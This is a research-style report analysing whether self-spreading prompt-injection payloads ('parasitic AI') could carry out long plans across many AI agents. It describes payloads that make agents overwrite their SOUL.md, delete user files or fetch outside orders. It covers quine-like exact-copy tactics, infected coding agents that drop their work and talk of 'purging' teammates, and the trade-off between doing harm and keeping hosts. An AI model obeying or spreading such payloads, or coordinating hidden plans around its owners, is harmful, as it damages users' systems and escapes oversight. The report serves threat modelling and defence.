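The number of infected hosts is therefore a poor measure of whether a plan has survived. A parasitic AI might reach thousands of agents but by then consist only of a slogan and a request to pass it on.

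### Why the content changes

One cause of drift is that a new host already has instructions. The standard SOUL.md contains instructions to be helpful, resourceful and direct, and agents were often reluctant to overwrite it, especially those running on Haiku. They added the payload to it instead, then blended the two in their next message. One payload began with a doctrine that humans should set the goals while AI, being superior, decided how to reach them. Many hops later, this had become close to an ordinary job description. An agent described itself as resourceful and direct, reported that it was idle until humans gave it a goal, and considered writing monitoring scripts to keep busy.

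The other cause is that each agent tends to retell the message in its own words, usually more briefly. A payload about American dominance began as a claim that agents owed their autonomy to American technological civilization. By a late hop it had lost the nationalism and become a "protocol" acknowledging that the agents depended on Linux and on the type of processor they ran on.

Retelling changed the message, as Newport's game of telephone predicts, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the changes often moved it toward something the agents found more palatable. A harmful plan could therefore tend to lose its harmful part first. Drift would then act as a weak, unplanned safeguard that depends on what the host models find acceptable.

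Real hosts would probably cause more drift than these did. The researchers expect an ideology to be harder to preserve among more varied agents with more varied conversations. They also built a local imitation of Moltbook, the social network for agents, where the payload had to travel in posts. Their usual method of evolution produced nothing that spread there. Even when a post infected one agent, that agent's own posts were too diluted to infect others. The researchers got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only with a hybrid, in which an installation script overwrote the new host's SOUL.md, so no model had to retell the message.

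### Payloads that demand exact copies

Evolution produced another remedy. The payloads that preserved their content best included instructions to copy at least part of the text word for word. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare them to a *quine*, a computer program that prints its own source code. Similarly, an agent that follows the payload's copying instruction reproduces that instruction. Agents on Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to replace their whole SOUL.md with such a payload, while those on Haiku more often left SOUL.md unchanged and passed the text along in additional files.

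Exact copying worked especially well for payloads that asked for one concrete action. The researchers evolved four of these, with actions ranging from writing a text file that advertised a cryptocurrency to deleting files from a user's home directory. Infection rates fell a little at the second hop, mostly because the payload merged with the standard SOUL.md, and then stayed roughly constant. Infected agents didn't always carry out the action as specified. When told to run an installation script from an unknown source, some inspected it first.

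These payloads were much simpler than a plan. A single action is a settled instruction, the kind of content that notes preserve best, and it doesn't depend on what earlier hosts have done. The experiment supports the idea that a short fixed message can survive being copied through many hosts, but it gives much less reason to think that a strategy with several stages could.

The payload also spread more reliably when a host stored it in SOUL.md. About 88% of infected agents did this, and they infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. The other 12% stored it in another file and succeeded in only 17%. In 68% of the meetings in this second group, the infected agent caused the failure, typically because it overlooked the instructions when it woke up and never mentioned them. Hosts were also less reliable when they had their own work to do. Agents with coding tasks often got absorbed in their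 project files and forgot to pass the payload on, which would presumably happen often among agents that people use for real jobs.

OpenAI has found exact copying in its own simulations. It says its GPT-Red model attacks other models by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, OpenAI was using GPT-Red in June to train GPT-5.6 to resist attacks. OpenAI added a requirement that each injection also get the target to repeat the injection somewhere public. GPT-Red found injections that did this, and OpenAI described them in a post on September 25.

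In the simplest case, a user asked an assistant to answer an email about a training session. Hidden text in the email asked for a reply in Spanish with the entire original email quoted at the end. The assistant complied, so its reply carried the same request to the recipient. Quoting an email is normal behavior for an assistant. It also leaves the wording unchanged, so a payload that spread this way should change very little.

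Other attacks did more damage. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that a fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. In a third test, messages on the workplace chat service Slack gradually drew an agent away from its task until it reposted the injection. The email and file attacks worked on research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack attack on GPT-5.5.

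Cross points out that OpenAI's examples show one agent reproducing an injection, but no second agent picking it up. The examples cover only the first half of a hop, so they provide no evidence about drift over many hops. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations. It now trains future models against attacks that include self-replication, and CBINEWS quotes it as expecting those models to resist such injections better.

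### Survival over five hops

*AgentWorm* has the most useful figures on how the copying method affects survival. In one experiment, the payload was left to spread from host to host for up to five hops without further help, in 30 chains for each of three routes. On the first route, each host wrote out the payload in a message to the next. On the second, it shared a link to a web page containing the text, and on the third, it recommended a skill package.

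The last column of the table is the chance of completing five hops, calculated by raising the success rate for one hop to the fifth power. This assumes that every hop is equally likely to succeed and that the hops are independent. For rewritten text, the result is 0.74⁵, or about 0.22.

| Route | Success per hop | Average chain length | Chance of completing five hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that each host writes out | 74% | 3.0 hops | 22% |
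| Web page | 86% | 4.1 hops | 47% |
| Skill package | 96% | 4.8 hops | 82% |

Small differences in the chance of surviving each hop compound quickly. Over 20 hops, the skill package would have a 44% chance of surviving, while the rewritten text would have about a 1 in 400 chance.

The researchers attribute the losses on the first route to the rewriting. An order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a peer, and the instructions for editing the files became vaguer. This happened even though the infected host asked to see what the new host had saved, compared it word by word with the intended text and sent corrections. That check probably couldn't stop drift over several hops, because a host can compare the new copy only with its own version, which may already have changed.

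Drift also reversed the ranking of the routes. Writing the payload out was the most successful method when the researchers infected single agents running on MiniMax M2.5, the model they normally used, with a success rate of 96%, but it was the least successful in the chains. The two tests may not be exactly comparable, since the web page did better in the chains than in the single infections. Still, success with a first host seems to be a poor predictor of how far a payload will travel.

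The assumption of independence is only rough. If it held, the average chains would have been about 2.2, 3.3 and 4.4 hops long, but all three were longer, possibly because early hops succeeded more often than later ones. That would happen if the payload got worse as it traveled, and 22% would then be too optimistic for rewritten text. The figures are also imprecise because each route had 30 chains.

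The payload can spread even if any one chain is likely to break, because a host can pass it to several others. If each host tried to pass it to two new hosts and each attempt succeeded 74% of the time, a host would infect about 1.5 others on average, and the number of infected hosts would grow. Whether a single chain survives matters more when a plan needs a message to reach a particular host, such as the only one with access to a company's cloud account. The message may also have changed by the end of a completed chain. In the main trials, the researchers checked for keywords to decide whether a host had saved the payload, so a version with some altered wording could still pass.

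### How long a message can be

Biology has a similar problem, because genes also have to survive repeated copying with errors. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate the copying must be for natural selection to preserve a genetic sequence. Suppose the sequence has *L* letters and each is copied correctly with probability *q*. A copy is then perfect with probability *q*ᴸ. Suppose also that the original sequence leaves σ times as many copies as its mutants do. Selection can keep the original in the population only if

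σ × *q*ᴸ > 1.

When errors are rare, this is approximately the same as

*L* < ln σ / (1 − *q*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This limit is the *error threshold*. Beyond it, copying errors create mutants faster than selection can remove them, and the original sequence disappears even though it's the fittest. The longer the message, the lower the error rate it tolerates.

In a payload, each separate instruction corresponds to one letter. If the intact payload spreads twice as well as damaged versions and each instruction survives a hop 95% of the time, selection could preserve a plan of about 14 instructions. At 99%, the limit rises to about 69. Making the payload more infectious helps far less. At 95% accuracy, doubling the limit to about 28 instructions would require the intact payload to spread four times as well as damaged versions.

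The term σ may be the bigger obstacle for a parasitic AI. In the virus chain, diluted payloads infected new agents about as well as the originals. That makes σ close to 1 and its logarithm close to zero, so selection can't preserve a plan of any length. While the payloads were evolving, the researchers supplied the missing advantage by discarding versions that lost the ideology. Outside the laboratory, a version would outcompete others only by spreading better. Selection would therefore tend to preserve instructions that help it spread, but not a distant goal that doesn't.

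The comparison is limited because Eigen's basic model assumes a very large population, errors that strike each letter independently, and mutants that all reproduce equally well and never turn back into the original. A language model might drop a whole paragraph at once. It might also repair a damaged instruction by inferring its meaning from the rest of the text, which no gene-copying enzyme can do. Some instructions matter much more than others, and a host could receive several copies and compare them. Nobody has measured *q* or σ for real payloads, so the numbers above only illustrate how length, accuracy and advantage are related.

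### Copying, retelling and pointing

Exact copying prevents drift, but it also keeps the plan from adapting to events, which a plan that takes months has to do. If the plan relies on a password that expires or an account that its owner closes, hosts that receive later copies will keep trying to use it. A fixed text also can't record which steps other hosts have already taken. Its wording may work on one model and fail on another, and no host will rephrase it. Model providers can also search for the repeated text.

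A host that retells the plan can adapt it to its own circumstances, for example by explaining it differently to a mail assistant than to a coding agent, or by leaving out a step that no longer makes sense. But retelling can also change the goal, and a host has no reliable way to tell a useful adjustment from a distortion unless it can see the original.

A payload might combine a short core that hosts copy exactly with notes that they can rewrite. The core could hold the goal and the instruction to preserve it, and the notes the current state of the work. This would reduce drift in the goal's wording more than drift in how hosts interpret it. Successive hosts can interpret a broad goal such as "protect the network" differently even if its wording never changes, while a detailed goal is longer and harder to keep up to date.

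A link to a shared page avoids much of this. On *AgentWorm*'s web route, every host read the same page, so the tenth host got the same text as the first. One payload also directed hosts to fetch their current instructions from a web address at the start of each session. Whoever controlled that page could then change what all the hosts did without reinfecting them. Rehberger's hijacked agents got their instructions from a server in much the same way.

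Keeping the payload at one address creates a single point of failure. If a hosting provider takes down the page or a marketplace removes the skill, new hosts get nothing, and existing ones lose whatever they hadn't saved. Someone who seized the address could also use it to tell every host to delete the payload. Copies at several addresses would be harder to remove, but hosts might then follow different versions.

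In both of these experiments, people controlled the page or server. A parasitic AI would need a host to write the updates, using whatever notes that host could find about the plan so far. Each update would be a retelling with the same risk of drift, although a plan might need only a few dozen updates to reach thousands of hosts. A mistake in an update would reach every host that read it.

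## Does doing more harm cost it hosts?

Even a plan that survives copying can fail if it makes the parasitic AI lose its hosts. A host model may refuse the payload, or an owner may notice damage and wipe the agent. If harmful instructions make both more likely, a parasitic AI would have to leave some of its hosts' capability unused to keep those hosts.

### The trade-off in biology

Biologists call the damage that a parasite does to its host *virulence*. Early discussions, according to *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses*, concluded that parasites would inevitably become milder, because a parasite that kills its host destroys the only resource it lives on. Observations never confirmed a universal trend. The biologists Roy Anderson and Robert May offered a different explanation, which Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution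 of virulence*, illustrate with a standard formula:

R₀ = βS / (μ + ν + γ)

R₀ is the number of new infections that one infected host causes. The top of the fraction is the rate of new infections, where β is how easily the parasite spreads and S is how many hosts can still be infected. The bottom adds up the rates at which infections end because the host dies of something else (μ), dies of the infection (ν) or recovers (γ).

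A parasite that multiplies faster spreads more easily but also kills its host sooner, so β and ν rise together. If each increase in harm adds less spread than the last, R₀ is highest at a moderate level of harm. If spread keeps rising in proportion to harm, the most harmful parasite outcompetes the others, as *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* points out. The first evidence for the trade-off came from the myxoma virus in rabbits, according to *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs*. But Cressler and colleagues call direct demonstrations of it "surprisingly uncommon".

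For a parasitic AI, ν would be the rate at which owners wipe hosts because of what the payload does. Being noticed would matter more than killing the host. *Death is overrated* considers the same possibility in biology. A germ does damage by multiplying, which is also how it spreads, but much of the harm that a parasitic AI could do would put its hosts at risk without helping it spread. Deleting an owner's files doesn't bring the payload to another agent, and stealing them helps only if they contain useful contacts or credentials.

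How much harm a parasite can do also depends on how it spreads. Most models predict that parasites which survive outside a host can do more damage and still spread, although Cressler and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this by changing the route. Similarly, a payload on a message board can infect new agents after an owner has wiped the host that posted it. Parasites that pass from parent to offspring tend to be milder, and experiments strongly support this. The closest equivalent is a payload that spreads when an owner copies a workspace to another machine, which owners would do only with agents that work well.

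### Personas that people carried

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes something similar among chatbot users. (Lopez calls an AI persona parasitic when it harms its user; this report uses the term differently.) Lopez read hundreds of accounts, possibly thousands, mostly on Reddit. In a typical case, a user of OpenAI's GPT-4o came to believe that the chatbot had awakened as a persona preoccupied with spirals, consciousness and its own continuity. The user then posted prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. The personas relied on people to copy and post these prompts.

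Psychosis was the exception, and many cases seemed harmless, but Lopez judged most of them parasitic, mainly because the persona reinforced false beliefs. Users who broke away most often did so because of "a lie too blatant". This fits the idea that a persona loses carriers when it goes too far. But the evidence is observational, has no comparison group, and would miss people who had harmless relationships with a persona and never posted about them.

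*Persona Parasitology* (2026) uses the biological theory to predict which personas do the most harm. A persona in a long private relationship should be fairly mild, because it depends on the user coming back. One that gets users to post widely can do more damage, and one that spreads through the training data of future models could do the most, because the user only has to upload some text. Once AIs pass a pattern directly to each other, nothing selects against harm to humans.

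That last prediction doesn't quite fit a parasitic AI, because owners still decide whether its hosts keep running. An owner would probably notice missing files or a large bill, but might never hear about harm to strangers. The trade-off should therefore protect owners better than it protects everyone else.

*Persona Parasitology* also describes ways the analogy may fail. Text can be recombined more freely than genes, developers replace models within months, and people control the training and the platforms. Models can also reason about what works, so a host might avoid an action because it foresees that the action would get it wiped. A parasitic AI could therefore become milder without first losing hosts.

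One of its predictions was that personas would split into distinct strains by late 2026. A commenter argued that new cases had largely stopped with the end of GPT-4o. That would leave few strains to compare, and would suggest that the cases came from one model's tendencies rather than from an idea passing between models. Lopez's own account partly supports this explanation, since GPT-4o started the vast majority of the cases in it.

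*On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) raises a related objection. Lopez had noticed personas using the same unusual vocabulary in apparently separate conversations, but the chatbots had learned from largely the same text, and users were also copying from each other's posts. Results from Papadopoulos and colleagues strengthen the objection. When they had a model write new payloads, themes of consciousness and persistence appeared in 96% of them before any selection for spread, compared with 99% of the successful evolved payloads. Similar personas can therefore appear in many places without spreading between them, so Lopez's cases are weak evidence about how harm affects spread.

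### A coding team with one infected member

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the effect of harmful content more directly. They put six agents on a shared software project for 30 turns each. One started out infected and could only send messages. The other five could write code, run commands and message each other. At the end, the system warned these five that it was about to wipe their contexts and gave them a last chance to save notes. An agent counted as infected only if its MEMORY.md file clearly advocated the ideology.

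The harmful ideologies (dominance by one country and AI supremacy) generally spread less well than the mostly harmless ones (whale welfare and AI welfare). The difference depended heavily on the model. AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The researchers developed the harmful payloads on Gemini, which partly explains its result.

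The harmless payloads could still take over a team's work. In one trial, Haiku agents started writing software to translate whale sounds and planned to contact researchers, though they had no email access. When AI supremacy spread among Gemini agents, they stopped their assigned work, wrote declarations into shared files and tried to make the text persist. They also often discussed converting or "purging" uninfected teammates.

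Seriously harmful actions were rare. The agents took the most serious kind, sending commands to the cloud service that holds their machine's settings, in only one of 20 trials, and it caused no real-world harm. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well below 1% to about 25%. The agents also had little time and few tools, so the experiment can't show what they would have done with a company's accounts.

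The experiment also had no owner waiting for the software. A real owner might soon have noticed that the agents had abandoned the project to write manifestos. The experiment measured how often models accept a harmful payload, but not how many hosts the payload would then lose when owners noticed it.

### A one-paragraph warning

Papadopoulos and colleagues also added a paragraph to the standard SOUL.md warning that some agents had picked up self-spreading ideas, and telling agents not to comply if someone asked them to do something and pass it on. In the virus chain, this completely stopped the payloads containing a request for a concrete action. The researchers then evolved payloads against the warning on Haiku for 15 generations, but none of the more than 150 they tried got past the first hop. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the payload.

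A parasitic AI would gain nothing by doing less harm if its hosts had the warning or behaved as if they did. The warning is about copying, whether or not the content is harmful. Nearly every payload that spread had to tell its hosts to pass it on, so a harmless payload was about as easy to recognize as a harmful one. Sonnet 4.6 behaved as if it always had the warning, and the researchers couldn't get even harmless action payloads to spread on it.

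The written warnings in *AgentWorm*'s trials were much less effective. Even with the strictest one, skill packages succeeded half the time. That warning was about changes to workspace files. One about self-spreading text might have worked better, but neither study compared the two on the same models.

### Two thousand attempts on Moltbook

Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for spread outside the laboratory in a collection of 1.4 million Moltbook posts, running to March 18, 2026. They removed a large spam campaign, filtered the rest by keyword and had a model judge the remaining 35,000 or so. This left about 2,000 attempts, by about 400 authors, to start something self-spreading.

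They then looked for later posts with the same links, phrases or meaning, and found no confirmed chain from one agent to another. In nearly every case, a few accounts had written most of the posts, and activity faded when they stopped. The most prominent attempt invited agents to post in a particular forum and repeat the invitation in their future posts. Seven accounts with synchronized posts produced most of the traffic. Some other agents complied, but there was no sign that their posts led any more agents to join.

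Crustafarianism, a religion for agents, was a partial exception. It stayed active for a while after its main promoter slowed down, but it had become popular among humans, who may have sent their agents to join.

The forum invitation asked for nothing dangerous and still didn't spread beyond one hop, so being harmless is not enough for an invitation to spread. The keyword search would have missed attempts with unusual wording, and the collection didn't cover private messages.

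### When the payload seemed not to matter

*AgentWorm* appears to contradict the idea that doing more harm means losing hosts. In its OpenClaw trials, a payload that collected details about the host's machine succeeded in 69% of trials, one that used up computing resources succeeded in 62%, and one that fetched further orders from an outside address succeeded in 57%. The researchers concluded that success depended entirely on how the payload arrived, which they called "strict payload independence".

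That conclusion is too strong. Each payload had 750 trials, so a 12-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The route did matter more than the payload, with average success ranging from 51% for web pages to 82% for skill packages. But the payload's effect varied by model. Each figure in the table averages the three routes and is based on 150 trials.

| Host model | Collect machine details | Use up resources | Fetch outside orders |
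|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 84% | 75% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 85% | 69% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 63% | 53% | 51% |
| GLM-5 | 69% | 51% | 47% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 51% | 43% | 26% |

MiniMax, the most compliant model, accepted the payload that fetched outside orders more often than any other payload. The researchers consider this payload the most open-ended threat. On Kimi, the most resistant model, it succeeded only about half as often as the payload that collected machine details. A payload's content therefore seems to matter little on models that accept almost anything, but much more on models that often refuse.

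All three payloads also used neutral wording that made them look like routine maintenance, and none included a request to support AI supremacy. Both results can be right, because the coding-team experiment tested openly hostile aims and *AgentWorm* tested harmful commands that looked ordinary.

The action payloads that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested provide some evidence for this explanation. Haiku rejected every openly harmful ideology, but it passed on a payload that deleted a user's files, because the text presented the deletion as tidying up a shared machine. GPT-5.4 resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, yet was about as susceptible as Haiku to the action payloads. Disguise didn't always work, however, and a payload for stealing secrets failed completely on Haiku despite repeated attempts.

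The choice of models probably explains part of the difference too. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model in both the coding-team experiment and the *AgentWorm* trials, and it was susceptible in both. The models that resisted AI supremacy, from Anthropic and OpenAI, were not in the *AgentWorm* trials, where content hardly seemed to matter.

### The nominal and the usable ceiling

The *nominal ceiling* is the most a parasitic AI could do if its hosts obeyed every instruction and no owner interfered. The *usable ceiling* is the most it could do while keeping enough hosts to continue. Refusals and removals both lower the usable ceiling, and their effects multiply.

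Suppose each host approaches a new agent every five days. If half of those agents accept a mild payload and owners take 40 days to remove it, each host infects four others. If only a quarter accept a harmful version and owners remove it after ten days, each host infects an average of 0.5 others, and the payload dies out. These numbers are invented, but they show how a payload could spread well only while it did little harm.

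How much a rogue AI loses by being noticed also depends on how many other agents each host meets. *AgentWorm*'s projections assume that each host meets five others per cycle. If owners clean 5% of infected hosts per cycle, 95% to 97% of agents end up infected. If they clean half, 37% to 58% do. With only one contact per cycle, cleaning half ends the outbreak. The projections use laboratory success rates and a very simple network, so the percentages are not forecasts.

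The AI would lose far fewer hosts if only a few of them did harm. In the invented example, if one host in 50 did something that got it wiped after ten days and the rest lasted 40, the average lifetime would fall only to 39.4 days. The usable ceiling could therefore be close to the nominal one if a few hosts rarely did harm, and far below it if all of them did harm continuously. A parasitic AI that had finished spreading would also have less reason to protect its hosts.

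But this works only if the harmful instruction doesn't put off the other 49 hosts, and if the few meant to carry it out agree to. Some of *AgentWorm*'s hosts, the "asymptomatic carriers", spread the payload without executing it. A parasitic AI could keep agents like these as hosts and still be unable to use them for the job it needed.

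## Can a long plan succeed when no host knows all of it?

A plan that takes months would outlast many of the hosts that worked on it, and each host would see only a small part. Similarly, a company's warehouse worker can pack a crate without knowing what the customer wants it for, but somebody else keeps track of the order. A parasitic AI could organize its work in four ways, which differ mainly in where the whole plan is kept, if one exists.

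| Arrangement | Where the whole plan is | What it needs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared plan | In a store that many hosts can read | Hosts that find the store, return to it and keep it current | Someone deletes or alters the store, or hosts stop checking it |
| Succession | With one planning host at a time | A good handover before the planner disappears | The notes leave out something that the successor needs |
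| Tasks split beforehand | With whoever divided up the work | A correct division into tasks that one host can finish | The division is wrong, and no host sees enough to notice |
| No plan | Nowhere | Many hosts that react usefully to each other's traces | Hosts react to a misleading trace, or their reactions add up to nothing useful |

Real projects often mix these arrangements. For example, Carlini's compiler agents shared their progress files, but when they got stuck, Carlini also had to find a way to divide the work.

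### Reading the plan from a shared store

A host that works from a shared plan needs to remember only where the plan is stored. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would use a shared store without knowing that they shared it. Each trial gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a place to save named values. The prompts described this place as part of the agent's own workspace and didn't mention other agents. Two of the agents could each work out only one of two numbers, but the correct answer for both agents was the product or sum of those numbers, so each needed the other's number.

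When the two agents shared a store, both got the right answer in 49 of 50 trials in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in a separately built version. When each agent had a private store instead, they never did.

This success depended on one sentence in the prompt, which told agents to check their workspace again before submitting. Without it, agents running on GPT-6 Astra read each other's entries in one of 50 trials, down from all 50. They looked at the store only once, when it was still empty. Models also differed greatly in whether they wrote down intermediate results. In the original version, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents read each other's entries in all 40 valid trials, Claude Sonnet 5 agents in two of 50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro agents in none. But once another agent's entry was visible, agents read it in 493 of 501 trials.

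A payload could supply both habits by telling hosts to save their results and check the store again. But these agents had only two numbers to exchange, and their tasks used the same names for those numbers, so each agent knew what to look for. When a second researcher from the same group reworded the tasks, Astra agents found the joint answer in only 13 of 50 trials, though technical differences between the two versions may explain part of the drop.

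A longer plan also needs a way to assign work and catch mistakes. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes coding agents that coordinate through a shared board of issues. Some agents report problems, others write fixes, and others review the fixes before merging them. A manager agent assigns tasks and balances objectives. The review step is needed because errors can spread through a team with no central check.

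A company can control who can merge changes into its code. But a parasitic AI using a store that strangers' agents can all edit would have to rely on its hosts to respect the reviewer's decisions, and any of them could approve its own bad work. The store also makes the plan easier to discover, because an investigator who examines one host may find the store's address and read everything in it.

### Handing the work to a successor

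In a succession, one host understands the plan for a while and then passes it on. Ought (2018), a research nonprofit, built an app called Relay to test something similar with people. That autumn, 103 programmers volunteered to work on math problems that would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each had ten minutes in a shared workspace before handing the notes and code to someone new to the problem.

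The players spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players and still failed, probably because of a one-line bug that nobody found in ten minutes. One player recalled making the most progress when a predecessor had left a clear next step. On other problems, reading the notes used up the whole turn.

The experiment doesn't show how much worse a relay is than one person working alone. The players were inexperienced, and 15 of the problems had chains of five people or fewer. An agent can also read ten pages in seconds, but that helps only a little with an inherited mistake, because the successor still has to suspect that something is wrong and work out where.

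AI agents also misunderstand each other often. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) analyzed 1,642 records from multi-agent systems and found a coordination failure between agents in 53.3% of them. The share was 63% in the framework MetaGPT, which typically had four handovers per job, and about 62% in ChatDev, which typically had 14. So the number of handovers can't be the only factor, and some systems may lose much less at each handover than others.

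Succession has another weakness when owners can wipe hosts without warning. If the planner is wiped before it writes its notes, the latest part of the plan is lost. Several hosts could hold copies of the plan, but then each might take over and send the others conflicting orders.

### The arithmetic of long chains

If any error ruins the plan, 100 steps that are each 99% reliable will all succeed only about 37% of the time.

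Now suppose three hosts try each step independently and the majority answer wins. The majority is wrong only if at least two hosts are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

Each step then succeeds 99.97% of the time, and the whole plan succeeds about 97% of the time.

The last column below assumes that each host still has an error rate of about 1%, but that a fifth of the errors are shared, so all three hosts fail together on one step in 500. The remaining errors are independent.

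| Steps | One host per step | Majority of three, independent errors | Majority of three, some shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 97% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 74% | 11% |
| 10,000 | Almost zero | 5% | Almost zero |

More votes would remove nearly all the independent errors but none of the shared ones. With these numbers, even a million hosts voting on every step couldn't raise the chance of completing 1,000 steps above 13.5%.

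Hosts that run the same model are likely to make the same errors because they have the same weights. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models predict how individual people would vote, five times each. Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of the voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Using five runs instead of one did not reduce the errors for the group of voters that the models represented worst.

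Using different models doesn't necessarily solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting couldn't identify which one. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more similar among models from the same developer and among more accurate models.

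A formula shows how much this reduces the value of a large group. If ρ is the average correlation between the voters' errors, *N* voters are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 hosts would be worth about five. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.96 between Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek when they made stock-market predictions, which made their three votes worth 1.03. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% if their errors had been independent.

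Models may share misconceptions about hard subjects such as law and stock prices. Their errors on simple mechanical steps can be more random, and voting helps much more with random errors.

The chain calculation is also too pessimistic about plans that can survive a mistake. *MASIF* (2026) found that agents in multi-agent systems corrected 20.3% of intermediate errors themselves and worked around another 14.3%. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) points out that multiplying success rates can give an estimate that is too low or too high. The calculation underestimates how many chains finish without any error if the errors cluster in a few hard cases, and overestimates it if handovers add errors of their own.

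### A million steps, one at a time

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took voting much further. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks has 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks but failed with more.

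In MAKER, each agent made one move. Its prompt contained the general strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and its answer gave the next move and the new positions. The system collected answers for each move until one led every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because they often came from confused reasoning. Running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, MAKER finished the puzzle without an error.

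If the right answer comes up with probability *p* and has only one wrong competitor, the chance that it wins by *k* votes is

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

With an error rate of one in 1,000 per step, a two-vote lead would give MAKER about a 35% chance of completing the puzzle without an error, and a three-vote lead would give it about a 99.9% chance. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer puzzle would need only slightly more votes per step.

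The errors were independent enough for voting to work. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sample steps, it never failed on the same step both times. Still, a few steps in the full run were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

In MAKER, the researchers split the task into steps themselves and wrote the strategy into every prompt, while ordinary software passed along the positions and counted the votes. They wanted to test how well agents could carry out a plan, separately from whether the agents could devise one. They note that models often suggest the same strategy themselves, and they had promising early results with agents that split up multiplication problems, though that is a much simpler task than splitting up a campaign against a company.

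A parasitic AI would also be slow. If 1,000 hosts each woke every half hour and cast one vote, they would cast 48,000 votes a day. The puzzle needs at least 3.1 million votes, so solving it would take more than two months. A short conventional program could solve it almost immediately.

Splitting a task doesn't help if a single step is still too hard for the model. *LEAD* (2026) tried the same approach on a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, using the model o4-mini and 32 votes per step. The model's main problem was working out the result of a move correctly, and voting didn't fix it.

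The task can also be split into the wrong steps. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) gives the example of a system asked to name an earl's paternal grandmother. The planning model should have asked for the earl's father and then for the father's mother, but a weaker planner started by asking for the earl's mother. The search agent worked correctly in both cases, but the weaker planner had it looking for the wrong person.

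People find it hard to split up difficult work too. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that dividing any interestingly complex task produced "extremely large trees of work". Ought switched to dividing up the judging of answers. In one design, a judge who could read only 650 characters had to decide which of two experts was honest about a music review. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions, but for each question another judge, under the same limits, had to decide which expert's answer was honest. One such tree grew to 42 questions and 195 assignments for 22 people and was still unfinished after two months.

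Ought concluded that a few people would have to work on strategy for long, concentrated periods, although it had expected good strategies to emerge as more people tried to win. A parasitic AI that uses its hosts' spare minutes would have trouble getting such sustained work from them.

In a later experiment, Ought (2020) divided 49 arguments about movie reviews into steps and showed each judge only one. The combined judgments were correct for 69% of the claims with the best settings, which the researchers chose afterward, and for only 55% with another setting. The researchers looked closely at nine false claims that the judges had accepted, and found that eight had got through partly because judges overlooked missing evidence. Someone who sees one piece of an argument can spot a mistake in it, but will find it harder to notice that an essential piece is missing.

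### Building without a plan

Termites build elaborate nests, though no termite has a plan of the whole nest. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word *stigmergy* in 1959 for this coordination, in which animals respond to traces that others leave in a shared environment. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (2016) describes how termites repairing a nest first drop mud more or less at random. The small heaps prompt other termites to add mud to them, and they grow into columns.

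Theraulaz and Bonabeau, in *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, explain that insects coordinate their building mostly by responding to the structure of the nest. The traces they respond to don't have to be messages. In *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites* (Facchini, Rathery and colleagues, 2024), termites given clay pellets picked them up all over the clay but put them down mostly where the surface curved sharply or met a different material. The termites probably sensed these places by how quickly moisture evaporated there.

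Hosts could work in a similar way. One might save a list of a company's suppliers for its own use, another might find the list and add contact details, and a third might use those details to approach new agents. None of them would need to know what the others intended.

This works only if hosts come across each other's traces often enough. *Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) simulated agents on a grid. When agents were sparse, traces alone did no better than no memory. Above about one agent per five squares, traces beat individual memory by 36% to 41%. Hosts scattered across thousands of companies would be sparse in this sense unless the payload sent them all to the same place.

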